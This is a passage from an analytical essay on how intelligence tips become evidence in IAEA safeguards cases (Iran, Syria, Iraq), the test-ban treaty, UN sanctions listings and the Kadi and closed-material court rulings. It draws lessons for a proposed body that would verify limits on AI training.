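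The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad until 2018. The agency's own evidence supports these conclusions more strongly at some sites than at others. The agency has not publicly discussed the Israeli archive, so the last column below is an inference from what samples and measurements can reveal.

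| Site | What inspectors collected | What the agency concluded | What must come from other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Several types of uranium particle, and satellite images of containers | Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there | Which equipment the containers held |
| Varamin | Particles consistent with uranium conversion | Iran ran a secret pilot plant there from 1999 to 2003 | The dates, the list of equipment and how Iran sorted it for removal |
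| Marivan | Particles of depleted uranium | Iran tested explosives there in preparation for using neutron detectors | Almost everything about the tests |
| Lavisan-Shian | No samples, but a shortage in another laboratory's uranium accounts | Iran drilled uranium metal there in 2003 to make neutron sources for testing | That the drilling took place, and where |

According to Albright and colleagues, the agency has newly assessed that Iran carried out four tests with full-scale implosion systems at Marivan, and that it packed Varamin's equipment into 13 containers and considered five of them essential. Particles can show that processed uranium was in a building, but they cannot establish either of these details, which must depend on documents, photographs or people.

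In 2023 Iran suggested that a mine and chemical laboratory run by another country had left the uranium particles at Marivan. The agency accepted this as possible and stopped asking about the particles, but it did not change its assessment of the explosive tests. Once the particles had a possible innocent explanation, they offered little support for that assessment, so most of the case must have rested on other information.

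Iran goes much further in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), saying that the main assessments derive "entirely" from documents and claims supplied by Israel. It calls the photographs from Marivan unreliable and the documents about Varamin fabricated. Its complaint about the evidence for explosive tests at Marivan is reasonable, because an accused state can do little to rebut a photograph if it doesn't know who took it or when. But "entirely" is wrong for Turquzabad and Varamin, where the agency's own inspectors collected the particles.

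Iran attributes those particles to sabotage, which is possible but fits the evidence poorly. Careful handling of the samples doesn't rule it out, because someone could have contaminated the sites before the inspectors arrived. But a saboteur would have needed several types of uranium at Turquzabad, and according to Iran's own reply, the agency also found particles with the same signature there and at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. The agency found no evidence of sabotage when it assessed the claim in 2022, though Iran described new clues in May 2025.

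### What the Board ruled

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025).

The resolution, also published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is narrower than the report behind it. The preamble repeats the agency's conclusions about the old nuclear programme, but the ruling itself concerns Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. The Board could rely on letters Iran left unanswered, visits it refused and explanations the agency found technically implausible, without having to decide whether Iran had tested implosion systems in 2003. Iran had taken part in all of these exchanges and could contest the agency's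 account of them.

This reduces a ruling's dependence on secret documents but doesn't remove it. Inspectors judge an explanation's credibility by comparing it with what they believe happened. The Arms Control Association notes that the agency found some of Iran's paperwork on Marivan inconsistent with the agency's own evidence. If that evidence included a supplied photograph, the photograph was part of the reason Iran's answer counted as a failure to cooperate.

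The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It added that the Director General's inability to give assurance about the programme raised questions for the UN Security Council. At that point, an unresolved tip can count heavily against a state even without proof.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war in which the United States joined the strikes. By September, inspectors still had no access to the bombed facilities, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog says new Iran deal covers 'all facilities'* (2025). Iran and the agency agreed that month on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the Board passed another resolution, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). In a further resolution in June 2026, the Board recalled its earlier finding of non-compliance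 (IAEA, 2026).

More than six years passed between the first samples at Turquzabad and the ruling. The process was slow even without the refusals. The agency sampled the site in February 2019 and told its Board about the uranium nine months later.

### Dair Alzour, where the building was already gone

In Syria the tip arrived after the best evidence was gone. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert, in September 2007. Syria cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the site. The United States did not brief the agency until April 2008, when it alleged that the destroyed building had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the agency, criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for withholding the information.

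Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria refused to let inspectors return to the site or visit three others that might be connected with it.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The particles alone could not support this conclusion, because natural uranium can be present in many places besides reactors. The agency also relied on the building's size and layout, its supply of cooling water, and images taken before the bombing, some of them supplied by states. The next month the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and referred the case to the Security Council.

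Inspectors had a weaker sample in Syria than at Turquzabad, but they reached a more ambitious conclusion. They could have avoided this problem by finding only that uranium was present and that Syria had not explained it, but the Board would then have learned very little about a building that probably was a reactor. The agency instead wrote "very likely", which was more honest because it showed the Board how sure the agency was.

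The investigation resumed years later. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in September 2025 the agency reported that it had found processed uranium at one of the three related locations. A refusal can delay this kind of evidence for years without destroying it, because uranium particles are hard to remove completely. Inspectors found them at Varamin 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings there.

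Evidence from AI training may be much easier to destroy. An engineer can delete a model's weights and training logs in minutes, and the chips can go back to ordinary work the same day. Electricity records and copies held by a cloud provider might survive, but they could show only that a large computation took place, not what the model could do. A trigger body should therefore secure the records before it asks for an explanation. It could require developers to store logs and model checkpoints routinely with an outside custodian, so that inspectors do not reveal the tip by asking for them.

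### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In Iraq, inspectors had access and the tips were mostly wrong. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 after four years away. The Security Council asked all states to give the inspectors any information about banned weapons, including suggestions of where to look. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear questions.

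Blix's inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they withdrew in March 2003. Blix later said that about thirty of the sites came from intelligence tips. At a few of these, the inspectors found items such as illegally imported missile engines and a stash of undeclared documents, but they found no weapons of mass destruction at any of the thirty.

The inspectors found no weapons at any of the thirty sites. If each tip had independently had even a 10% chance of being right, that would have happened only about 4% of the time. The true figure was higher, because the tips were not fully independent and Iraq could have moved things before a visit, but the results should still have made governments less confident in their sources. Rockwood notes that the IAEA accepted that it could not prove a negative, but it could still look for signs of a revived nuclear programme. After finding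 none, it concluded with high confidence, and correctly, that no such programme existed.

The most famous failure involved documents that purported to show that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. American officials obtained copies in October 2002, and the IAEA asked for evidence of the alleged purchase in December. The United States gave the agency the documents in early February 2003, a week after President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

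The agency's staff quickly noticed that one letter, dated 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. They compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger and consulted outside experts. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

Much of the checking that exposed the forgery relied on public facts, such as who had been foreign minister in a given year, and none of it required an informant or a secret method. Keeping the documents secret had protected the source, but it had also kept the error from being found. This is a good reason to let someone outside the provider's intelligence service examine a document early, even if it will never be more than a lead. The examiner should be able to consult people who know the subject, since a forged training log might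 fool an intelligence analyst but not an engineer who has worked with the same chips.

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence directly to the Security Council. He played recordings of intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The account of the laboratories depended heavily on an Iraqi defector who later admitted he had lied.

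Powell's audience could judge how persuasive he was but had little way to check his sources. Inspectors could test the claims that named a place. One pair of photographs appeared to show a munitions depot that Iraq had cleaned up before an inspection, with a decontamination truck nearby. Blix replied nine days later that the depot was a declared site, that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. He could answer this way only because his staff knew the depot. Most Council members lacked that knowledge, and nobody could give a similar answer about a mobile laboratory with no known location.

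The process of turning leads into evidence was working in early 2003, in that inspectors were visiting sites and discarding bad tips. It could not prevent a war, because the governments that wanted one did not base their decision on what the inspectors found. A trigger body could fail in the same way if states are free to act on a tip while inspectors are still checking it.

### The test-ban treaty's inspection clause

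The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 explicitly allows the use of intelligence as a lead. The treaty is not yet in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, and nobody has therefore tried this procedure on a real suspected violation.

Under Article IV, a state that suspects a secret nuclear explosion may request an on-site inspection. It can base the request on data from the treaty's network of monitoring stations, on technical information from its "national technical means", such as satellites and sensors, or on both. It must have obtained the national information in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. Negotiators left room for disagreement about what that allows. When China signed, it declared that it opposed the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty.

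The request goes to an Executive Council of 51 states, which has 96 hours to decide and needs at least 30 votes to approve it. Inspectors should arrive within six days of the request and may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an explosion, such as radioactive gases and aftershocks. The Council then reviews their report and considers whether there was a violation. If it decides that the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the inspection and suspend its right to ask for another.

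The treaty therefore separates the decision to inspect from the decision about a violation, and it penalizes bad tips, which the IAEA's arrangements do not. But it does not bar states from using national intelligence when they decide whether there was a violation, because another paragraph of the same article provides that nothing prevents them from using such information for the treaty's purposes. A Council member could still use a satellite image to settle an ambiguous inspection report.

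The deadlines would suit a trigger body better than the IAEA's years of correspondence, but the vote would not suit it. To win 30 votes, a state has to show much of its information to dozens of governments, including friends of the accused, before any inspector has left for the site. The accused also learns of the request almost immediately. An underground explosion leaves traces that a state cannot remove in six days, but a laboratory could delete its logs in that time. For AI, a small panel with security clearance could approve the first inspection within hours, and the full membership could then vote only on what the inspectors found.

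## Secret information in United Nations sanctions reports and listings

When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions on named people, a panel of experts reports on violations, a committee of states chooses whom to list, and governments around the world freeze their assets. One government's cautious suspicion can pass through all three stages and lead to a worldwide asset freeze, even if nobody else has seen the evidence.

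### From a panel's report to a frozen bank account

The Security Council runs a separate set of sanctions for each conflict or threat, usually with its own committee and often with its own panel of experts. The experts interview witnesses, collect documents and receive information from governments. They may report that a businessman smuggles arms, but the report is not binding, so his bank can keep serving him.

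A listing is binding. A government proposes a name to the sanctions committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, and the committee normally decides by consensus, with or without a panel's report. For the list of people linked to Al-Qaida, the proposing government must supply a "statement of case" with as much detail as possible and mark the parts that may become public. The committee uses those public parts to write a summary of its reasons, which it puts online, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013).

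Every UN member must then carry out the listing, and the UN Charter places this duty above the member's obligations under other treaties. In *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, Biersteker and van den Herik (2026) point out that individuals have no legal standing before the committees, so the listed person cannot argue his case there.

Doubts about a person's role tend to be left out of a listing, because a bank has to freeze the account whether the committee was almost certain of the role or only thought it likely. In March 2026 the Al-Qaida committee, whose list now also covers ISIL, added an Iraqi man. The press release from the UN Security Council (2026) describes him as ISIL's financial management officer and gives his mother's name. It presents his role as fact and refers readers to the committee's website for the reasons.

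### The standards for panels

In December 2006, a working group of the Security Council published methods for expert panels in report S/2006/997. Panels that follow it try to rely on verified documents and on what the experts have seen themselves, and to corroborate everything else with independent sources. They withhold a source's name if publishing it would put someone in danger. They also try to give the people they accuse a chance to reply before the panel's report comes out.

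These standards are only guidance. In Resolution 1732 the UN Security Council (2006) took note of them "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same. They also cover only how experts investigate, so a committee of states can list someone on information that a careful panel would have considered too weak to publish.

Some experts interviewed for the *Compendium* of a high-level review of UN sanctions called the 2006 report useful. They wanted clear, public methods partly because they thought governments feel safer sharing information with a panel when they know how it works. Nobody has measured this effect, but it suggests that a body can encourage governments to share secrets by being predictable as well as discreet. One proposal would have let panels read the UN's internal cables for background, on condition that they never cite them publicly without the originators' consent.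 This is similar to the terms on which war crimes courts accept information for use only as a lead.

### A figure from "one Member State"

The panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea until 2024 could not investigate inside the country, so it often depended on governments for information. In its March 2021 report, the panel reported that North Korea had stolen about $316.4 million in virtual assets, such as cryptocurrency, between 2019 and November 2020. It attributed this figure to "one Member State" and did not say which.

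The wording is fair because it shows that the panel did not make the estimate. But readers cannot tell whether the state traced the transactions, copied a private company's figure or had a reason to exaggerate. The decimal point makes the number look more reliable than an anonymous source can justify. Anyone who later writes that "the UN" estimated the thefts at $316 million leaves out the attribution to a state, which was the panel's only warning.

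The same state could benefit from its own anonymity. Suppose it proposes a hacker for listing and cites the panel's report in its statement of case. The committee would then have a government's allegation and a UN document that seems to confirm it, and only the state and the panel would know that both have the same origin.

A trigger body that publishes inspection reports would face the same risk. It could forbid a state to cite any passage that rests on the state's own tip, and enforce that rule by keeping a confidential record of who supplied what. Its inspectors should also mark each claim they have not checked in the same sentence as the claim, since people who quote a report rarely quote its chapter on methods.

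### What the Ombudsperson can see

At first a listed person could not challenge a listing at the UN. From 2002 he could ask his own government to take up his case with the government that had proposed the listing. From 2006 he could write to a UN office called the Focal Point, which forwarded requests without judging their merits. European courts were not satisfied, and in 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. Lang (2021) writes in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* that a court was never a realistic option in the negotiations.

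The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the petitioner and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. The test is whether there is enough information to form a "reasonable and credible" basis for the listing, according to a legal opinion quoted in Chatham House's *UN Sanctions, Human Rights and the Ombudsperson*. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's and doesn't specify how likely the allegation has to be.

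Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list unless all fifteen committee members agree to reject the recommendation. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the committee has never rejected one. The government that supplied the secret information therefore cannot keep someone on the list simply by objecting.

The Ombudsperson has no power to demand a secret file and has had to negotiate access with each government separately. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson lists formal agreements with Austria and Romania and less formal arrangements with 19 other states, the first with Switzerland in February 2011 and the most recent listed with Iraq in June 2022. Syria agreed in 2016 to share information case by case. Britain, France and the United States have arrangements, but the Council's other two permanent members, China and Russia, are not on the list. The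 United States made its arrangement in November 2015, almost six years after the Council created the office.

The petitioner learns much less, from a letter that gives the outcome and whatever facts may be made public. The full report goes to the committee, and even an interested government needs the committee's approval to see it, with redactions to protect confidential material. The committee approved six of seven requests in one reporting period, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017). The office acknowledges that it may be unable to pass on classified material, but argues that an independent person's reading of it still makes the process fairer.

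If a government refuses to share its file, the Ombudsperson must decide whether the remaining information is enough. A bare allegation should not survive a detailed answer from the petitioner for long, so a government that wants to keep someone listed has a reason to share. The results are at least consistent with this, since 62 of 84 completed requests (74%) had succeeded by early 2021 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021).

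But outsiders cannot tell how many people came off the list because a government withheld its evidence, and how many because the evidence was wrong or they had cut their ties with Al-Qaida. If the committee refuses a request, the office never reveals the petitioner's name (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). This protects the petitioner but prevents outsiders from checking whether the office treats similar cases alike.

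### The Kadi rulings

EU courts approached the same problem by asking what a government could prove when someone sued. The leading case began on 17 October 2001, when the UN committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, at the request of the United States. The EU added him to its own list two days later and froze his assets.

Kadi sued. In September 2008 the EU's top court held that it could review EU measures that carry out UN sanctions, and that the EU had violated his rights by telling him nothing about the evidence. It gave the EU three months to correct this. In October the UN committee released a summary of its reasons, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, forwarded to Kadi with 19 days to answer. He asked to see the evidence and sent documents, including proof that Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had decided not to pursue criminal investigations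 against him. The Commission kept him on the list.

The Commission had frozen a man's assets for years but could not have shown him the evidence, because it had never received any. It was defending the decision in court with only a text of about a page.

In July 2013 the court ruled for Kadi again. Its judgment explains how judges should treat each reason for a listing:

1. They check that the reason is specific enough for the person to answer.
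2. If he disputes it, the authority has to show that it is well founded. He doesn't have to prove his innocence.
3. The judges can ask for supporting material, including secret material. The authority doesn't have to produce everything, but what it produces must support the reason.
4. If it produces nothing, the judges decide from the public summary and the two sides' arguments. They disregard any reason that this material cannot support.
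5. If it produces secret material, the judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, they ignore it. If it is, they can have a gist prepared, and they consider how much less the evidence proves because the person could not answer it.
6. The listing stands if at least one reason is specific, substantiated and sufficient on its own.

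None of the five reasons against Kadi survived.

| Allegation in the UN summary | Kadi's answer | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| He ran a foundation that belonged to Al-Qaida's network and joined Al-Qaida in 2001 | It was a charity and had closed by 1998 | Nobody produced evidence of the link |
| In 1992 he hired a man with ties to Osama bin Laden | He hired him for refugee work and knew of no such ties | It might have justified a listing in 2002, but was too old to justify one alone in 2008 |
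| A militant leader said in 1995 that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man | Nobody could check the statement |
| People may have planned an attack at a bank he partly owned | He invested for commercial reasons, and auditors found no sign of terrorist funding | Nobody produced evidence of the meetings |
| His Albanian companies passed money to extremists | He disputed this as too vague | The summary named no companies, dates or recipients |

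The committee wrote only that planning sessions "may have taken place" at the bank, but this cautious wording did not lessen the freeze on Kadi's assets. The court accepted that a listing may rest on suspicion, provided that someone can show the suspicion is justified.

The Commission also relied on weak corroboration in its defence. It argued that the militant's statement and the suspicions about the bank each partly confirmed that Kadi had used his position for more than ordinary business. But it had found both in the same summary, and without the underlying material it could not know whether they came from independent sources or a single informant.

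The fifth step, on how much untested evidence proves, matters most to the distinction between leads and evidence because it lets judges count closed material but give it less weight. In the invented example from the start, an independent tip that was four times as likely if the allegation was true than if it was false raised the probability of a violation from 40% to 73%. If the judges cut that factor to two because the laboratory had no chance to explain the intercept, the probability would be 57%, which is still more likely than not. Even a large discount may therefore not change the outcome for the laboratory.

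The rule that one good reason is enough also has a drawback. An authority can publish five accusations, support the one it can safely disclose evidence for and leave the other four unproven. The person stays on the list, and the unproven accusations can still damage his reputation. But the rule keeps a justified listing from failing because of a careless extra paragraph. According to CEJE (2013), a centre for European legal studies, the court used the rule again in 2013 when it set aside a lower court's ruling in favour of Kala Naft, an Iranian state company under nuclear sanctions.

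The UN removed Kadi from its own list in 2012, before he won, on the Ombudsperson's recommendation. It did so although the United States, which had proposed his listing, had no access arrangement with the office at the time. In March of that year, a US court had upheld his separate American listing "across the board", according to Chatham House. The result of a review evidently depends a great deal on who conducts it and what test they apply.

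A trigger body would face the Kadi problem once it needed governments to enforce its orders. A developer under a halt could sue the government that imposed it. If that government had only the trigger body's summary, a court that followed the Kadi rulings would strike down the halt, even if the secret evidence in the trigger body's files was strong. The provider of that evidence would therefore have to consent to sharing it with judges in every country that might enforce the order. Many intelligence agencies would refuse, so it is safer to base the order on test results that any court can see.

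### Reforms since 2024

Only people on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list can go to the Ombudsperson. Biersteker and van den Herik count 879 names on the UN's sanctions lists in 2025, of which 536, or 61%, were on lists other than that one. Those people can still go only to the Focal Point.

In July 2024 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2744, which strengthened the Focal Point (UN, 2024). The Focal Point can now spend up to four months gathering information and two more passing questions and answers between the petitioner and governments. It then writes a confidential report for the committee that made the listing, but unlike the Ombudsperson it may not recommend a result, so the committee can read the report and take no action.

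Putting even this into practice has been slow. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (2025) advertised the post in March 2025, eight months after the resolution. When Biersteker and van den Herik completed their article, the Secretary-General had not appointed anyone, largely because the Council's permanent members disagreed. Biersteker and van den Herik fear that the Focal Point, the weaker model, could become the norm, since it covers fourteen sanctions regimes and the Ombudsperson only one.

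Biersteker and van den Herik's best evidence for the Ombudsperson comes from lawsuits. Courts around the world concluded 50 challenges to UN listings between 2000 and 2023. Before the office opened in 2010, all but one of the 19 challenges came from people on the Al-Qaida list. All 13 that have ended since 2017 came from people on other lists. Biersteker and van den Herik conclude that the Ombudsperson works and that courts recognise it. Their conclusion is plausible, but they also note that some courts now refuse to hear a case until the person has gone to the Ombudsperson, which would reduce the number of lawsuits even if the office worked badly.

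The office has become less active. It had accepted 111 petitions by March 2024 and received no new ones in the following six months, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). It still occasionally gets people removed from the sanctions list. The most recent case recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) and earlier notices was in February 2025.

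### Does prevention justify the secrecy?

Governments that defend secret listings argue first that they must act quickly, because someone who learns that a freeze is coming can empty his accounts in an afternoon. The EU court accepted this in 2008 and allowed the authorities to give their reasons when they first list someone, or as soon as possible afterwards. But they must hear the person before deciding to keep him on the list.

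They also argue that a freeze needs less proof than a conviction because it prevents future harm rather than punishing past crimes. The Council's treatment of Syria supports the view that a listing differs from an ordinary verdict. In 2025 it removed the country's new president and interior minister from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, and delegates welcomed the step as a help to Syria's economy, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2025). The Council had changed its view of the two men's future, although their pasts were the same. The case is unusual, because few people on the list come to lead a government.

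Protecting sources is a stronger argument for lasting secrecy, because an informant inside a terrorist group may be in danger for decades. The EU's member governments added that if every court could review UN listings, sanctions would no longer apply uniformly, and states would have to choose between disobeying the Security Council and disobeying their own judges.

The objection is that "preventive" measures can last for years, as they did for Kadi, who spent eleven years on the UN list. The EU court noted that a freeze seriously disrupts a person's work and family life and exposes him to public suspicion, whatever its purpose. It also cited a 2012 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that the UN's own review procedures did not give listed people effective judicial protection.

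The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing, but not denying one for years. Protecting sources can justify withholding a document even at that later hearing, but it does not make an untested allegation more likely to be true. Conflicting court rulings can make sanctions less uniform, but governments could largely avoid them by giving the UN a reviewer whom courts trust. The Ombudsperson was meant to be that reviewer.

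For AI training, the case for acting first is fairly good. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can usually resume after a short halt, and a few days' delay does much less harm than a decade of frozen assets. But a company could lose its place in the market during a halt of several months, and a rival state might have supplied the tip. UN listings normally have no end date, so the listed person has to start the review. A trigger body could take on that burden itself by making any halt based on secret information expire within days unless its inspectors have found evidence they can show the developer.

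## When courts let a ruling rest on material one side cannot see

If a halt lasted longer than a few days, the developer might sue, and the government might want to show the intercept to the judge but not to the developer. Many courts would allow this. In cases about terrorism, immigration and security clearances, governments can often prove part of their case with closed material, and the courts try to make up for the other side's disadvantage. The government would then be openly using the intercept as evidence rather than only as a lead, and the fairness of the ruling would depend on how much the developer could still challenge.

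### Four safeguards

Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court for immigration cases involving national security, has unusually detailed rules on closed material. The Court of Justice of the European Union quotes them at length in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013).

The simplest safeguard is partial release, in which the provider agrees to show the affected party some passages of a document and blacks out the rest. The party can dispute whether the document is genuine or what a visible phrase meant, but it cannot tell whether a hidden passage would change the meaning, so someone else has to read the whole text. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's Rule 70, judges could not order a provider to produce the rest. A British minister, by contrast, must file closed material with the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), along with anything the minister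 knows of that helps the other side.

A gist lets the affected party answer the accusation, for example with an alibi, but not challenge the witness or document behind it. If SIAC orders a gist and the minister refuses to hand it over, SIAC cannot force him, but it can make him concede the point or forbid him to rely on it. The state therefore keeps its secret but may lose the argument. Governments also contest gists because a summary can reveal too much. In Northern Ireland, a coroner investigating the 1994 killing of Liam Paul Thompson wanted to include gists of secret documents in her findings. Two courts in Belfast supported her, but the UK Supreme Court sided with the government, according to Newswav's *Government wins Supreme Court challenge over disclosure of sensitive material*.

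A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the closed material and represents the affected party's interests in the secret hearing. He can cross-examine the government's witnesses and argue that the government should disclose more. This is the only one of the four safeguards that lets someone on the party's side challenge the secret evidence. But once a British special advocate has seen the material, he may not discuss the case with the party unless SIAC permits it. The party can still write to him through a lawyer, but he may only acknowledge receipt. If he asks SIAC for permission to say more, the minister learns of the request and can object.

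This is a severe handicap in a technical case. An advocate who reads in an intercept that an engineer mentioned a loss of 0.70 needs to ask the laboratory how it calculated the figure. A trigger body could let him send the laboratory a standard set of questions about all its recent training runs, so that he gets the answer without revealing which run the intercept concerned.

The weakest safeguard is review by the judge alone. The judge reads everything, but the affected party sees nothing and can only guess at what to deny. Canada's Supreme Court made this point in a 2007 case about security detention, asking, "How can one meet a case one does not know?" A judge can notice that two reports contradict each other but cannot know that the accused was abroad during the week in question.

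Review by a judge alone works better for secret material that nobody is using to prove the case. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's court, drew this distinction in two British criminal cases, and it is close to the distinction between a lead and evidence. In *Jasper* (2000), the court accepted that a trial judge could read evidence the prosecution did not intend to use and keep it from the defence. In *Edwards and Lewis* (2004), it found the same procedure unfair because the secret material may have concerned a fact the judge had to decide.

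### How the court sorted the detainees in A and Others

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain detained foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture abroad. It held some for more than three years without a criminal trial. Eleven complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose February 2009 judgment in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* is the leading one on closed material. The court found that the detention scheme discriminated unjustifiably against foreigners. It separately examined whether the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) had let each man effectively challenge the suspicions against him.

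SIAC had only to decide whether the minister's suspicions were reasonable, which is much easier to show than guilt. It had seen both open and closed material, and special advocates had taken part. The European judges had no basis for finding that SIAC had kept too much secret in any of the appeals. But the detention had seemed indefinite, so the judges required substantially the same guarantees as in a criminal trial. Each man had to have a real chance to answer the allegations.

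Two of the eleven had already left Britain, so the court assessed nine cases.

- Five men had received detailed open allegations about particular telecommunications equipment they had bought, documents linked to named suspects, and meetings with dates and places. They could answer these, so the procedure was fair.
- Two men stood accused of raising money for terrorists. One could see that large sums had passed through his bank account, and the other could see evidence of fraud. Neither could see what connected the money to terrorism, so the procedure was unfair.
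- Two men knew little more than that the government thought they belonged to certain extremist groups. SIAC itself had called the open evidence insubstantial and relied largely on closed material. This was also unfair.

The fundraising cases are the most useful for a trigger body because the problem was which evidence was secret, not how much was open. The man with the bank records could see plenty of evidence, but not the link on which his guilt depended. A laboratory could be in the same position if the body showed it every record of a large computation but kept secret its reason for thinking the computation was a prohibited training run rather than, say, a weather simulation.

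### What "sole or decisive" means

The judges held that a procedure is unfair if the open material contains only general assertions and the decision rests "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material. They took the phrase from earlier cases about criminal convictions that depended on witnesses the accused had no chance to question.

The judgment leaves room for secret evidence to be decisive in some cases. The European Court of Human Rights said that a detainee might be able to defend himself even if most or all of the evidence stayed secret, provided that the allegation was specific enough. For example, if the government says that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can tell his special advocate where he really was without knowing who reported him.

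An accusation that a laboratory trained a model past the agreed limit would be vague unless it named the model, the data centre, the approximate dates and the measurement that crossed the limit. Laboratories keep far better records of their work than most people keep of their travels, so a gist with these details would often let a laboratory answer in full. It could produce the training logs and show, for instance, that the loss figure was not comparable with earlier ones.

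A trigger body could still choose the stricter rule and refuse to make any finding that would fail without the closed material. It would then have to set its standard of proof carefully, because a higher standard makes it depend more on secret evidence unless its inspectors also find more evidence they can disclose. Suppose open tests put the probability of a violation at 60%, and a secret tip that is four times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false raises it to 86%. If the body requires only that a violation be more likely than not, the open tests are enough. If it requires 80%, the finding would need the tip, so the body could not make it.

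British judges soon had to apply the ruling to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without imprisoning them. The Law Gazette's *Closed material* reports three men's challenge to their orders before the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. On 10 June 2009 the court ruled for the men because they had received only general assertions and could not give their special advocates useful instructions.

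Special advocates had found the same thing in practice. When a parliamentary committee examined SIAC, nine of the thirteen then serving described serious difficulties in representing people who could not instruct them. An older Canadian procedure let the equivalent lawyer stay in contact with the person they represented even after seeing the secret file. This gives a better defence but makes the lawyer more likely to reveal secret information by accident.

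### ZZ and the essence of the grounds

Four years later the EU's top court went further than *A and Others* in one respect. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years and had a British wife and eight children. In 2006 Britain barred him from returning on security grounds. SIAC dismissed his appeal because it was satisfied he had been involved with the Armed Islamic Group, an Algerian militant network, in the mid-1990s.

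SIAC admitted that it had told him little of the case against him and nothing on the critical issues. He knew that police had found some of his belongings in 1995 at premises in Belgium where an extremist kept weapons. He answered other allegations, about travel, contacts and large sums of money, and SIAC found parts of his answers credible. It still rejected his denial of involvement, for reasons it gave only in a closed judgment.

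The British Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what should happen if even a summary of the accusation would harm national security. The EU court answered that the person must "in any event" learn the essence of the grounds. The evidence behind those grounds can stay secret if the state proves that disclosing it would, for instance, endanger an informant or reveal an investigative method. The judges must then consider how far the secrecy weakens that evidence, as in Kadi's sanctions case, which the EU court decided the following month.

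When the case returned to London in January 2014, the Court of Appeal accepted that confidentiality could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds (WLR Daily, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)*, 2014).

The distinction between grounds and evidence is helpful, but the two can be hard to separate. "Your model crossed the limit in October" is a ground, and the recording of the two engineers is evidence. But if only those engineers knew about the October result, stating the ground can expose the interception, just as conceding a fact can. Under *ZZ*, the state must choose between taking that risk and weakening its case.

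### Regner, where the court accepted silence

The main European ruling in favour of secrecy concerns Regner, who was a Czech vice-minister of defence until the authorities revoked his security clearance. He could not do his full job without it. The authorities relied on a report from the intelligence service and told him nothing about its contents. He suspected that the service was punishing him for refusing to cooperate with operations he thought illegal. The Czech courts observed that he had offered no evidence of this, and he replied that he could not disprove a report he had not seen.

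In September 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to seven that the proceedings had been fair. Independent judges had seen the classified documents. They had the power to order disclosure if the secrecy was unjustified and to consider every aspect of the case, including arguments that Regner had not made. The majority added that Czech law could have allowed him at least a summary of the accusations, and that the Czech courts should ideally have explained more about their review. The majority also noted that prosecutors had later charged him with taking part in organised crime and helping to manipulate public contracts.

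Support for the procedure was weaker than the vote suggests. Two of the ten judges in the majority thought the right to a fair trial did not apply to a security clearance at all. Only eight of the seventeen therefore endorsed a procedure in which the official learns nothing, and seven rejected it.

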